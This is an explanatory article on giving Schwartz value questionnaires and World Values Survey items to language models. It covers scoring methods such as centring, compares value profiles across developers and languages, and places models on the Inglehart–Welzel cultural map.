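# Schwartz and World Values Survey profiles of language models across languages and developers

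## The two kinds of value survey and how a language model answers them

Psychologists and sociologists have long measured human values by questionnaire, and since about 2022 researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They treat the answers as a value profile, the set of scores a model receives on all the values an instrument measures, taken as relative priorities. Two kinds of survey recur in this work. The first is a family of value inventories designed by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the psychological testing of models, found his theory the most widely used. The second is the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of social, political, religious and moral attitudes, repeated in waves since 1981. Value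 inventories and attitude surveys measure different things, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaires

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A value such as honesty can matter at home, at work and in politics, whereas an attitude concerns one object or policy. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements he considers universal: the needs of the individual as an organism, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival of the group.

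| Higher-order group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
| Conservation | Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break expectations |
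| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Openness to change, partly self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

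The ten values form a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so self-direction, at the bottom, is next to universalism, at the top. Neighbouring values share a motive. For example, personal success (achievement) tends to strengthen authority over others (power), and authority tends to strengthen success. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking novelty undermines keeping old customs, and pursuing one's own success tends to obstruct helping others. Two oppositions therefore summarise the circle: self-transcendence against self-enhancement, and openness to change against conservation.

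Unlike a plain list, the circular order of the ten values predicts a pattern in how they correlate with other variables. If religiosity correlates most strongly with tradition and least with hedonism, its correlations with the other eight values should decrease steadily from tradition to hedonism in both directions around the circle. According to Schwartz, samples from 67 nations support this structure, although individuals differ widely in which values they put first. He treats the circle as a continuum that can be divided into however many values are convenient. A refined version has nineteen values. It splits universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for justice and care for nature, and adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image.

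*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four questionnaires Schwartz built on this theory. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 57 abstract terms, each with a short explanation, such as social justice (putting injustice right and caring for the weak). Respondents first pick their most and least important values, then rate the others relative to these on a nine-point scale from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale has more positive points than negative ones because people in pretests used the positive side more.

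The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) uses descriptions of people instead of abstract terms. A respondent reads a short description, for example of someone to whom having a good time matters (a hedonism item), and rates how similar that person is to them. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The 57-item version, called the PVQ-RR, has three one-sentence items for each of the nineteen values. Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the items for one value agree with each other, averages .57 across the ten values on the 21-item version and .77 on the PVQ-RR, so the longer version is more precise. A small difference between two values on the 21-item version may therefore be noise.

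The numbering of the answers also varies. Schwartz's comparison uses 0 for "not like me at all", studies of models usually number the six answers from 1 to 6, and GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the 21-item version, uses 1 for "very much like me". Under the GESIS coding, a researcher has to invert the ratings before scoring, or the profile will rank the values in reverse order.

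### The World Values Survey

WVS interviewers ask people what they think about particular matters. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, as having blocks of questions on social attitudes and stereotypes, happiness, trust and membership of organisations, religion, ethical norms and political participation. Answer scales differ from item to item. The question about trust in other people offers a choice between two statements, while the one about whether abortion is justifiable has a ten-point scale. The answers therefore do not form a single profile, so researchers either condense the model's answers or compare them, item by item, with the distribution of human answers.

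Any one attitude depends on several values at once. Schwartz illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was lower among people who gave more importance to conformity and tradition, and higher among those who gave more importance to universalism and hedonism, so one cannot tell from a person's answer alone which of the four values produced it.

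Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, adds that answers to attitude items change with circumstances. His example is the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's battery, which separates "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, from "post-materialists", who put self-expression first. Respondents choose among goals for their country, one of which is fighting rising prices. When Clarke and colleagues (1999) replaced that goal with creating more jobs, the number of people classed as materialist changed substantially, and whether it rose or fell depended on whether unemployment or inflation was the more pressing problem at the time. Schwartz was arguing for his own scale, though he grants that Inglehart's is short, grounded in theory and related to much that survey researchers care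 about. Still, the effect of changing one item is a reason for caution when inferring deep priorities from a WVS answer, whether it comes from a person or a language model.

The same battery is one of ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values is based mainly on the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an autonomy index, which records whether people want children to learn independence and determination, or obedience and religious faith. The axis from survival to self-expression values is based mainly on happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, the justifiability of homosexuality, and post-materialism.

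Analysts extract the two axes statistically from individual answers, then average the scores within each country, weighting respondents to match the population. In the reconstruction by Greco and colleagues, principal component analysis of the standardised answers gives two components, PC1 and PC2. The horizontal coordinate is 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and the vertical coordinate is 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. The two components account for 39% of the variation in the ten indicators, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents. Researchers place a model on the map by applying the same calculation to its ten answers.

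### Giving the survey to a model

The Schwartz and WVS questions were written for people, so a researcher has to settle several details before a model can answer them. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) describe their choices fully enough to serve as an example. They gave the PVQ-RR to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Google's Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). Newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

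The prompt begins with an instruction, which in one study stayed close to the questionnaire's own. It told the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each person described is "like you", "without elaborating on your reasoning". The portraits come in male and female versions, and because neither clearly fits a model, half of the runs used each. "Like you" is also a strange phrase to address to a model, so some researchers add a persona, such as a name or an age and occupation. The answers then describe the persona.

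The wording of a question affects a model's answers more than one would like. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) gave Google's 2022 model PaLM four versions of the WVS question on the importance of religion, including "how important" and "how unimportant". Similar small changes to a question about family produced divergent answers from LaMDA, another 2022 Google model.

A model can be given one item per prompt or the whole questionnaire at once. When all 57 items are in a single session, the model's earlier answers stay in its context and may make its later answers more consistent with them. Separate prompts remove that influence but cost more on commercial models. Rozen and colleagues used a single session for their main results, then had the two Llama models answer the items one at a time as a check. Under the plain instruction, the match between Llama 3.1 70B's value order and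 the human one differed significantly between the two methods. In other cases the difference was often not significant, and neither method reliably produced a closer match to the human order.

A model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software takes the most probable word every time, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers, while at higher settings the answers vary. Rozen and colleagues ran each prompt 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7. Each set of 300 answers comes from one model, so its spread reflects the temperature and whatever the researcher varied in the prompt, not differences between respondents. At temperature 0, some of Gemma 2 27B's value scores had no variance, so their correlations could not be computed. Johnson's procedure uses the probability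 of each answer option directly instead of drawing answers. It averages over paraphrases of the question, corrects for the model's tendency to favour particular options, and compares the result with the human distribution.

The researcher then has to parse the model's text into numbers. Most runs in the study by Rozen and colleagues produced clean lists of scores, but they dropped one condition because Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0 gave unusable output when the prompt contained demographic details. A model may also decline to answer, for instance by replying that it is an AI and has no personal preferences. The researcher can discard the run, repeat it or reword the instruction, but each can distort the results. If a model declines questions about power more often than questions about kindness, discarding the refusals changes the profile.

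The score for a value is the mean of the ratings on its items. It is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, for reasons that Ye and colleagues set out. The items may have been in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce familiar answers. This is a real possibility because Schwartz's repository holds each of his questionnaires in 35 to 45 languages. Models also tend towards socially desirable answers. Finally, the questionnaire may not measure in a model what it measures in a person. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the general requirement that an instrument measure the same thing in the same way in each group compared, and statisticians have tests for it at different levels of strictness.

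### Centring

Both people and models vary in how they use a rating scale. Some respondents, for example, rate nearly everything high. This is a form of response bias, a tendency to agree, or to pick a certain number or option position, regardless of the item's content. Value researchers usually correct for this by centring, which subtracts a respondent's mean rating from each score so that only relative priorities remain.

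Suppose one model rates benevolence, universalism, self-direction, security and power at 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them at 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2. On the raw scores, the first model appears to value both benevolence and power a full point more than the second. Centring subtracts each model's mean rating (4.8 for the first and 3.8 for the second) from its ratings, which gives both models the same profile of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −1.8.

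Centring corrects only for a uniform shift in the ratings. A model that answers 4 whenever an item is hard to rate will have a flattened profile, and subtracting the mean does not restore the lost differences between values. Centred scores also always sum to zero, so when one rises, at least one other must fall, which affects any statistic computed from them.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

Studies of models use "consistent" for at least four findings, which are easy to confuse. A researcher might give the same questionnaire to several models in two languages.

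- *Same levels*: each model gives the same ratings in both languages.
- *Same value order*: within each model, the values keep their order of importance, for instance benevolence above self-direction above power.
- *Same model ranking*: on a single value, the models keep their order relative to each other, so that whichever scored highest on benevolence in one language still does in the other.
- *Same structure*: the relations among values hold, so that respondents who rate benevolence higher rate power lower, as the circle requires.

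The centring example already shows how two of these differ, since the levels are a point apart while the value order is identical. The invented scores below show how the rest differ.

| Model | Language | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| B | First | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C | First | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| A | Second | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| B | Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
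| C | Second | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Every model puts benevolence first, self-direction second and power last in both languages, and the averages over the three models are the same. But the ranking of the models on benevolence reverses, with A highest in the first language and C highest in the second. A study that reported only the value order or the average profile would miss this reversal and find perfect consistency. A check on power alone would also miss it, because the models' ranking on power does not change. The relation between the two values changes as well. In the first language, models that score higher on benevolence score lower on power, as expected for values on opposite sides of the circle, but in the second language they score higher on power. Centring the scores does not change any of these conclusions.

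In real data too, a model can match the human order of values without matching the relations among them. Rozen and colleagues compared value order and structure with human data separately. For structure, they placed the nineteen values on a plane so that strongly correlated ones lay close together, rotated the picture to match the human one as closely as possible, and summed the remaining squared distances. When Gemini Pro answered at temperature 0 under various personal names, its value order was close to the human order. The published ranks give a Spearman correlation, which compares only order, of about .84. But the misfit in structure was 0.71. It fell to 0.11 when the prompt instead told the model to answer as a person who holds some stated value.

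### The order that people give

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, provide the human baseline needed to judge the value order that models produce. They analysed SVS ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, then checked the result on schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. In the 13 national samples, benevolence came first, self-direction and universalism tied for second, and security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power followed in that order. The teachers' order correlated .98 with this one and the students' .96. Weighting world regions equally made almost no difference. Of all the samples, 83% correlated at least .80 with the common order.

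Schwartz and Bardi concluded that a group's value profile is misleading when read in isolation, because most of it is what nearly every group would show. The same applies to language models, which learn from human writing. If models from several developers all rank benevolence, universalism and self-direction high and power low, they have reproduced the most common finding in the field, and their agreement is weak evidence of anything special to models or to how companies train them.

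High correlations with the human order can also overstate agreement, because much of the correlation can come from the rejection of power. Rozen and colleagues took their human figures from a later data set of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, who answered the PVQ-RR. On the centred scores, the two power values are at −1.33 and −1.40, tradition is at −0.72, and the other sixteen are between −0.26 and 0.79. A respondent who rated the two power values low and everything else exactly alike would have a profile that correlates .79 with the human means, or .53 using ranks alone.

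A model's ranking of values is more informative where it differs from the human ranking. People in the same data rate care for nature slightly below their own average, at −0.10, which ranks it twelfth of nineteen values. Placing it near the top therefore distinguishes a model from the typical human respondent, which a high benevolence score could not do.

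## Schwartz questionnaires given to models from several developers

Since 2023, researchers have given Schwartz's questionnaires to models from different companies and compared their profiles. In almost every group tested, the models rate some form of concern for others high and power low. It is harder to say how much the developers differ beyond that, because some studies compare the differences with the variation between repeated runs of a model, while others compare them with people's answers.

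### What the profiles have in common

Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, made an early comparison of chatbots' values, with their use in mental health care in mind. In August 2023 they tested Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each chatbot answered the full PVQ-RR ten times at its default settings, each time in a separate browser tab, and the researchers centred the scores.

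They changed Schwartz's instruction, telling each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style and asking how well each statement matched the style the creators wanted. They ran a slightly reworded version ten more times, and the answers were highly consistent. But this question is about a company's intentions. A chatbot might describe those correctly, perhaps from company documents in its training text, and still give advice that reflects other priorities.

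The researchers used the median score of 49 cultural groups on each of the nineteen values as a human benchmark, drawing on data from 53,472 people that Rozen and colleagues also used. All four chatbots scored above the median on universalism and below it on achievement, face and power. All but GPT-3.5 scored above it on self-direction and below it on societal security. On both benevolence and conformity, some chatbots scored above the median and others below it.

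These results rest on one-sample t tests, which divide the difference between a chatbot's mean and the human median by the standard error of the chatbot's ten runs. If the runs average 0.2 points above the median on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t value is about 6.3, well past the study's threshold of 2.53. A chatbot with a high t value therefore differs reliably from the median human group, but the difference may be small and the chatbot may still lie well inside the range of ordinary human groups.

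Later studies of newer models found a similar emphasis. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to popular models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and reported that the models generally favour universalism and other prosocial values. In the Smith School of Business interview *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, Loewen-Colón said the panel consisted of nine models as they were in February 2025, and that most were high on care for everyone and low on the wish to acquire power.

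*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of item and got somewhat different results. It asked 44 models how close various replies to real users' questions came to their own thoughts, and scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values. With a few exceptions, the models had similar profiles, high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Universalism was roughly neutral, although the questionnaire studies place it well above the human level. Security was among the top values, although Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had found it low. Both methods found low power and low achievement, and also high self-direction if GPT-3.5 is excluded. Low power is the least informative of these results because people also rank power last.

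### Where the developers differ

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also tested whether they could tell the four chatbots apart by their answers. They treated each chatbot's ten runs as a group and used linear discriminant analysis to find the weighted combinations of values that best separated the groups. Two combinations, both statistically significant, accounted for more than 99% of the separation. The researchers concluded that each chatbot has its own profile.

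The conclusion holds in the sense that a chatbot's runs resemble each other more than they resemble another chatbot's. But discriminant analysis can perfectly separate two models that differ by only a tenth of a point on one value, as long as that difference is the same in every run. A good separation is also easy to find with 40 runs, ten values and only four groups. The differences may matter little in practice. In the same study, the researchers gave each chatbot two dilemmas, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition, ten times each. The chatbots chose universalism or self-direction in all 80 answers, so their choices on these dilemmas did not distinguish them.

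Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether DeepSeek rates self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement lower than Western models do. He expected this difference because DeepSeek comes from a Chinese company and was trained largely on Chinese text, so he reasoned that it should reflect a collectivist culture. He gave the 40-item PVQ, with its usual instruction, to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. The study had no human sample, so the models can only be compared with each other.

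He analysed the ratings with a Bayesian ordinal regression, which treats the six possible answers as ordered steps without assuming that the steps are equally large. The probability that a rating is at most *k* is

P(Y ≤ k) = logit⁻¹(τₖ − η),

where τₖ is a threshold for that step and η is the sum of the coefficients that apply to the item and the model. The starting point is Gemini's rating of an openness-to-change item, for which η is zero. A coefficient β multiplies the odds of a rating above any given step by *e* to the power β, which gives the last column below.

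| Term | Coefficient | 95% interval | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence item | 1.265 | 0.669 to 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Self-enhancement item | −0.487 | −1.127 to 0.118 | 0.61 |
| Conservation item | −0.002 | −0.44 to 0.439 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.478 | 0.062 to 0.919 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | −0.376 | −0.918 to 0.186 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek on self-transcendence, in addition | 0.354 | −0.711 to 1.403 | 1.4 |
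| DeepSeek on self-enhancement, in addition | −2.08 | −5.28 to −0.096 | 0.12 |

All three models give clearly higher ratings to self-transcendence items. Segerer predicted that DeepSeek would show an additional preference for self-transcendence and would rate self-enhancement items lower. The additional preference is indistinguishable from zero, but DeepSeek's odds of a higher rating on a self-enhancement item are, as predicted, lower, at about an eighth of what its general rating level would suggest. The interval runs from odds reduced by a factor of 1.1 to odds reduced by a factor of nearly 200, so the data support the direction of this difference but barely constrain its size.

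Segerer did not centre the ratings. The separate coefficients for ChatGPT and DeepSeek partly make up for this, because they account for each model's tendency to rate everything high or low. DeepSeek's raw average ratings were far below the other models' on both self-enhancement and openness, but close to theirs on conservation. Relative to its own average, then, DeepSeek gives more weight to conservation than the other two do. This would fit a collectivist reading at least as well as the self-enhancement result does, but the regression doesn't test it because it has no extra term for DeepSeek on conservation.

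DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings suggest a more mundane source for the difference than culture. On an item about success and impressing people, it replied that as an AI it has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it did not want to impress anyone, but it counted being evaluated by users and developers as a kind of success and chose "a little like me". DeepSeek seems to have been denying that a program can be ambitious, rather than rejecting ambition as a value. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its rating, but Segerer does list a design choice about the chatbot's role as an alternative to his cultural explanation.

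Loewen-Colón and colleagues found notable differences between models in benevolence, self-direction and adherence to rules. In the Smith School of Business interview, Loewen-Colón said that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek gave more weight to following rules, while Grok and Llama were higher on self-direction in thought and action. He thought culture might have some influence, because Mistral is French and DeepSeek Chinese. Claude, however, is American, like Grok and Llama, so the two groups do not divide by nationality. He also warned that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that developers tend to replace their models before anyone has analysed the old ones.

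One or a few models per company are weak evidence about companies. Zhang and Han (2026) ran a larger study, *Do AI Models Have Values?*, which is summarised in a table of earlier instruments in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring cultural values with scenarios. Zhang and Han gave the complete 57-item SVS to 30 models from ten developers, asked for numbers only, and repeated the trials until they had over 50,000 observations. Six of the models also answered in Chinese. They found a correlation of 0.67 between contrasts in the SVS scores and a persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers associate with a character trait. If that result holds up, the questionnaire answers are related to something inside the model that researchers can measure without asking it questions. The table gives no value scores by developer or language,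 so it does not show whether the Chinese answers differ.

### Agreement with 50,116 Europeans

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University measured how closely each model agrees with individual people. They used 47 questions from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one of the questions make up the short PVQ. The rest ask for opinions on matters such as trust in other people, gender equality and the rights of gay men and lesbians.

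The study's models are much newer than those in the earlier panels and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers count ten models, though two are Mistral Medium 3.5 at different levels of reasoning effort. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, without a system prompt. The models could answer in free text, from which the researchers extracted a number. They took the most frequent answer as the model's answer and left out eight questions that some models refused.

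The alignment score compares one person with one model on one question:

A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options.

If a person answers 2 on a six-option PVQ item and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Identical answers score 1, and opposite answers, 1 and 6, score 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. Averaging over the questions gives the person's alignment with the model, and averaging over people gives the figures below. The last column shows how often a model gave the same answer in all 20 runs.

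| Developer | Model | Mean alignment | Questions with one answer in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 53.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 49.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 72.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 76.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.608 | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0.611 | 28.3% |
| Mistral | Large | 0.708 | 66.0% |
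| Mistral | Medium 3.5, high effort | 0.584 | 35.8% |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5, medium effort | 0.581 | 32.1% |

The scores in the table depend partly on how a model uses the response scale, so they don't rank how human the models' values are. The score uses uncentred answers, so a general habit of rating high or low lowers a model's alignment. It also favours cautious answers. On a six-option item, an answer of 3 is at most three steps from any person's answer, so it always scores at least 0.5, while an answer of 6 can score 0.17. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale, and these two models have the highest scores in the table. The researchers also checked whether extreme answering could explain their findings about groups of people. They concluded that it could not account for the core findings, though it might play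 a part for these two models.

Much of the study concerns which people the models agree with. Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each respondent's alignment score from their country alone. Country explained 27.8% of the variation for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.3% for Mistral Large and between 15% and 22% for the other models. The remaining variation is among people of the same country. These percentages do not measure how much of a model's profile comes from any national culture, and a low percentage does not show that a model is neutral. A model that sticks to the middle of the scale will be at a similar distance from nearly everyone. Mistral Large and Opus 4.7 have the smallest differences between country averages.

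Adding fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, raised the explained share to between 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 and 42.8% for Opus 4.7. The country effect hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country the same social composition, so differences in composition could not account for it.

On the 21 PVQ items alone, country explained a much smaller share for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5 than it did on the full set of questions, and much less than the social characteristics did. Country remained clearly the better predictor only for Opus 4.6. Europeans of different nations apparently differ more in their opinions on public questions than in their basic values, as the distinction between attitudes and values would suggest. A claim that a model "aligns with Sweden" therefore depends heavily on whether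 the questions were about values or policies.

### Versions of one developer's model

In the Ghent scores, models from the same developer are close together, except for Mistral's. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are 0.010 apart, and the two DeepSeek models 0.003. The three Claude models span 0.046, and the lowest of them is 0.108 above the nearer of the two GPT models. Mistral Large, however, is 0.124 above the nearest setting of Mistral Medium 3.5 and only 0.005 from Claude Opus 4.6, so switching from Mistral Large to Medium 3.5 changes the score more than switching to a Claude model. Reasoning effort made almost no difference to Medium 3.5's score.

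Two models can have the same agreement score but different profiles, since they can be equally far from the average European in opposite directions. Profiles also vary among models from the same developer. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5 was the exception on self-direction and societal security, while GPT-4 fell on the same side as the models from Google and Anthropic. Han and colleagues found that the larger models in a family have bigger differences between their values, and that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini score significantly higher on benevolence than the average of its other models. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, identified model size and the language of the question as main sources of differences in cultural values.

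World Values Survey results hint at something similar, though the source is weak. The investor Tunguz, discussing a chart from *The Economist*, notes that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lie at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values, while DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o nearly coincide.

This weakens Segerer's comparison in particular. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model and ChatGPT 4o is not, so the difference in self-enhancement might come from the type of model, or it might be specific to R1. The DeepSeek models were the least stable in the Ghent runs, which suggests that a DeepSeek profile needs many repetitions before anyone interprets it. Before attributing a trait to a developer, one would want to find it in several versions and sizes of the developer's models and check that it is larger than the differences among them.

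### Why the profiles resemble each other

The models' value profiles are more alike than one might have expected. Competing companies build the models separately, in different countries, and Hadar-Shoval and colleagues point out that no established principles govern how a company should shape its model's values. The literature offers four explanations for the resemblance, which lead to different predictions.

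The simplest explanation, that the models repeat the ordinary human value order, probably accounts for power being at the bottom. It does not explain why power is lower than in the median human group, or why the models depart from people in the same direction. If the models only repeated the human order, their scores would be close to the human median on every value, and they would agree most on benevolence, which people nearly everywhere put first. The chatbots in the 2023 panel instead differed from the median on several values and split on benevolence.

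Overlapping training text could explain that direction. Developers draw on much of the same internet, and the people who write most of it are not a representative sample of humanity. If this explanation is right, the profile should already be present in a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Models trained on different text should also differ. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, 2025) supports this second prediction. It compared GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot on individualism and acceptance of unequal power, and each model's judgements followed the dominant norms of the culture its training text came from. But different developers also trained the two models as assistants, under different rules, and a comparison of two models cannot separate these causes. Segerer's failed prediction about self-transcendence and Loewen-Colón's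 grouping of Claude with Mistral and DeepSeek are both weak evidence against a simple link between the language of the training text and the profile.

In the Ghent data, the models agreed more with Europeans who are better educated, richer and less religious, and the pattern was similar across models. When Wightman and colleagues grouped respondents by time online, the models agreed best with those who spend the most time there and those who spend the least. The better educated, richer and less religious are roughly the people one would expect to dominate the internet, and heavy users may have written more of the training text, but this cannot explain the agreement with people who are hardly ever online.

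The third candidate explanation is similar post-training. After a model has learned from text, developers train it on examples of good replies and on human or automated judgements of its answers, usually to make it helpful, honest and harmless. An assistant trained this way would plausibly score high on benevolence and low on power, whichever company trained it. If this explanation is right, base models should lack the profile, and it should appear with post-training. Versions of the same base model should also differ when their post-training differs. DeepSeek's standard reply that it has no personal ambitions looks like a product of post-training, since few people describe themselves that way in writing. Wightman and colleagues observed that most models either decline to answer questions about gender equality and gay rights or answer in favour of equal rights, and this also looks like a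 product of post-training.

The most direct way to test whether a model's values come from its training text or from post-training is to give it the same questions before and after post-training. *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison and found no significant value orientation in base models. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, increased conformity, and further alignment training made the values more diverse. The lack of a profile in base models suggests that the values come from post-training, but this evidence is limited for two reasons. First, a base model often doesn't treat a questionnaire as something to answer, and the resulting noise would look like an absence of values even if the text had left a clear tendency. Second, Biedma and colleagues object to measuring models only with value systems designed for people, so their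 "conformity" need not be Schwartz's value of that name.

Their last result fits poorly with the usual post-training account. If alignment training makes values more diverse, it may explain the differences between developers' models better than the similarities. The similarities might come mainly from instruction tuning.

Finally, the models may be giving the answers that make a good impression. Caring for others sounds more admirable than wanting to be in charge, and the PVQ makes it easy to tell which value an item describes. The instruction in the 2023 study asked about the personality the creators wanted, which came close to asking for a company's ideal picture of its product. If this explanation is right, the profile should weaken when items no longer reveal the values they measure. Han and colleagues used replies to everyday questions as items, and the profile partly weakened. Universalism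 dropped to neutral, as the explanation predicts, but benevolence stayed high and power stayed low. The drop could have another cause, because a request for advice about a family quarrel gives a model little occasion to express concern for humanity or nature.

Good-impression answering and post-training are hard to separate, since a model rewarded for replies that people like will learn to make a good impression. A model that has only learned to describe itself well should show the profile when asked about itself but not in other tasks. If post-training shaped its conduct more broadly, some of the profile should appear in both. Comparing base and tuned models on several kinds of task would test whether post-training produces the profile and whether it extends beyond self-description. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable material. According to Didenko and colleagues,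 it includes 13 matched families of base and instruction-tuned models and measures values in several ways, from ratings to free replies. It covers only models whose weights are public, so it excludes the commercial models in most of the developer comparisons.

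## World Values Survey answers and the models' place among countries

Researchers can use the World Values Survey to see which countries a model's answers resemble, usually by placing the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map as if it were a country. Almost every model falls on the self-expression side of the map. Its exact position is much less certain, and so is any comparison of developers that relies on it.

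### From ten answers to a point

Because the ten answer scales differ (happiness runs from 1 to 4, the importance of God from 1 to 10), the researcher first standardises each answer against the human data:

z = (model's answer − human mean) / human standard deviation.

If people's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable average 4, with a standard deviation of 3, a model that answers 10 is two standard deviations above the human mean (z = 2).

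The researcher then multiplies each of the ten z-scores by its weight and adds the results to get PC1, and repeats this with a second set of weights to get PC2. The weights come from the principal component analysis of human answers, so the model's answers do not affect them. Finally, the researcher rescales both sums to the units of the published map.

A hypothetical model with PC1 = 1.40 and PC2 = 0.30 would have a self-expression coordinate of x = 1.81 × 1.40 + 0.38 = 2.91 and a secular-rational coordinate of y = 1.61 × 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.47. Its distance from a country is the straight-line distance, so it would be √(0.60² + 0.80²) = 1.0 from a country at (2.31, 1.27).

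A single answer can noticeably move a model's point. If the homosexuality question had a weight of 0.25 in PC1, changing the answer from 10 to 7 would lower z by 1 and PC1 by 0.25, moving the model 0.45 units to the left.

A country's position is an average over thousands of people, whereas a model usually gives one answer to each question. If 55% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, the country scores between the two options, but a model has to pick one. No country averages 10 out of 10 on a contested moral question, but a model can answer 10 every time. A model can therefore land well outside the area that countries occupy, even if its answers would not be odd coming from a person.

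### Five OpenAI models among 107 countries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this method. *PNAS Nexus* published it in September 2024. It covers five OpenAI models that are now old: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, released between 2020 and 2024.

The researchers built the map from 393,536 responses to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study from 2005 to 2022. They dropped five countries with missing questions, which left 107 countries and territories. They asked the models the questions in English at temperature 0, with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged the results over ten versions of that instruction, with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen"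 in place of "average human being". GPT-3 answered only one version, because OpenAI withdrew it before the researchers could test the others.

| Model | Nearest country | Distance | Distance from Jordan, the farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland | 0.20 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands | 0.21 | 4.34 |
| GPT-4 | Australia | 0.86 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden | 0.24 | 5.14 |

All five models leaned towards self-expression values to a similar degree. Tao and colleagues saw more variation on the traditional versus secular axis, with no trend over time, and they describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4 Turbo as more traditional. The two models are, however, at most 0.73 apart, because the researchers' own distances put Switzerland 0.45 from GPT-4o and 0.28 from GPT-4 Turbo.

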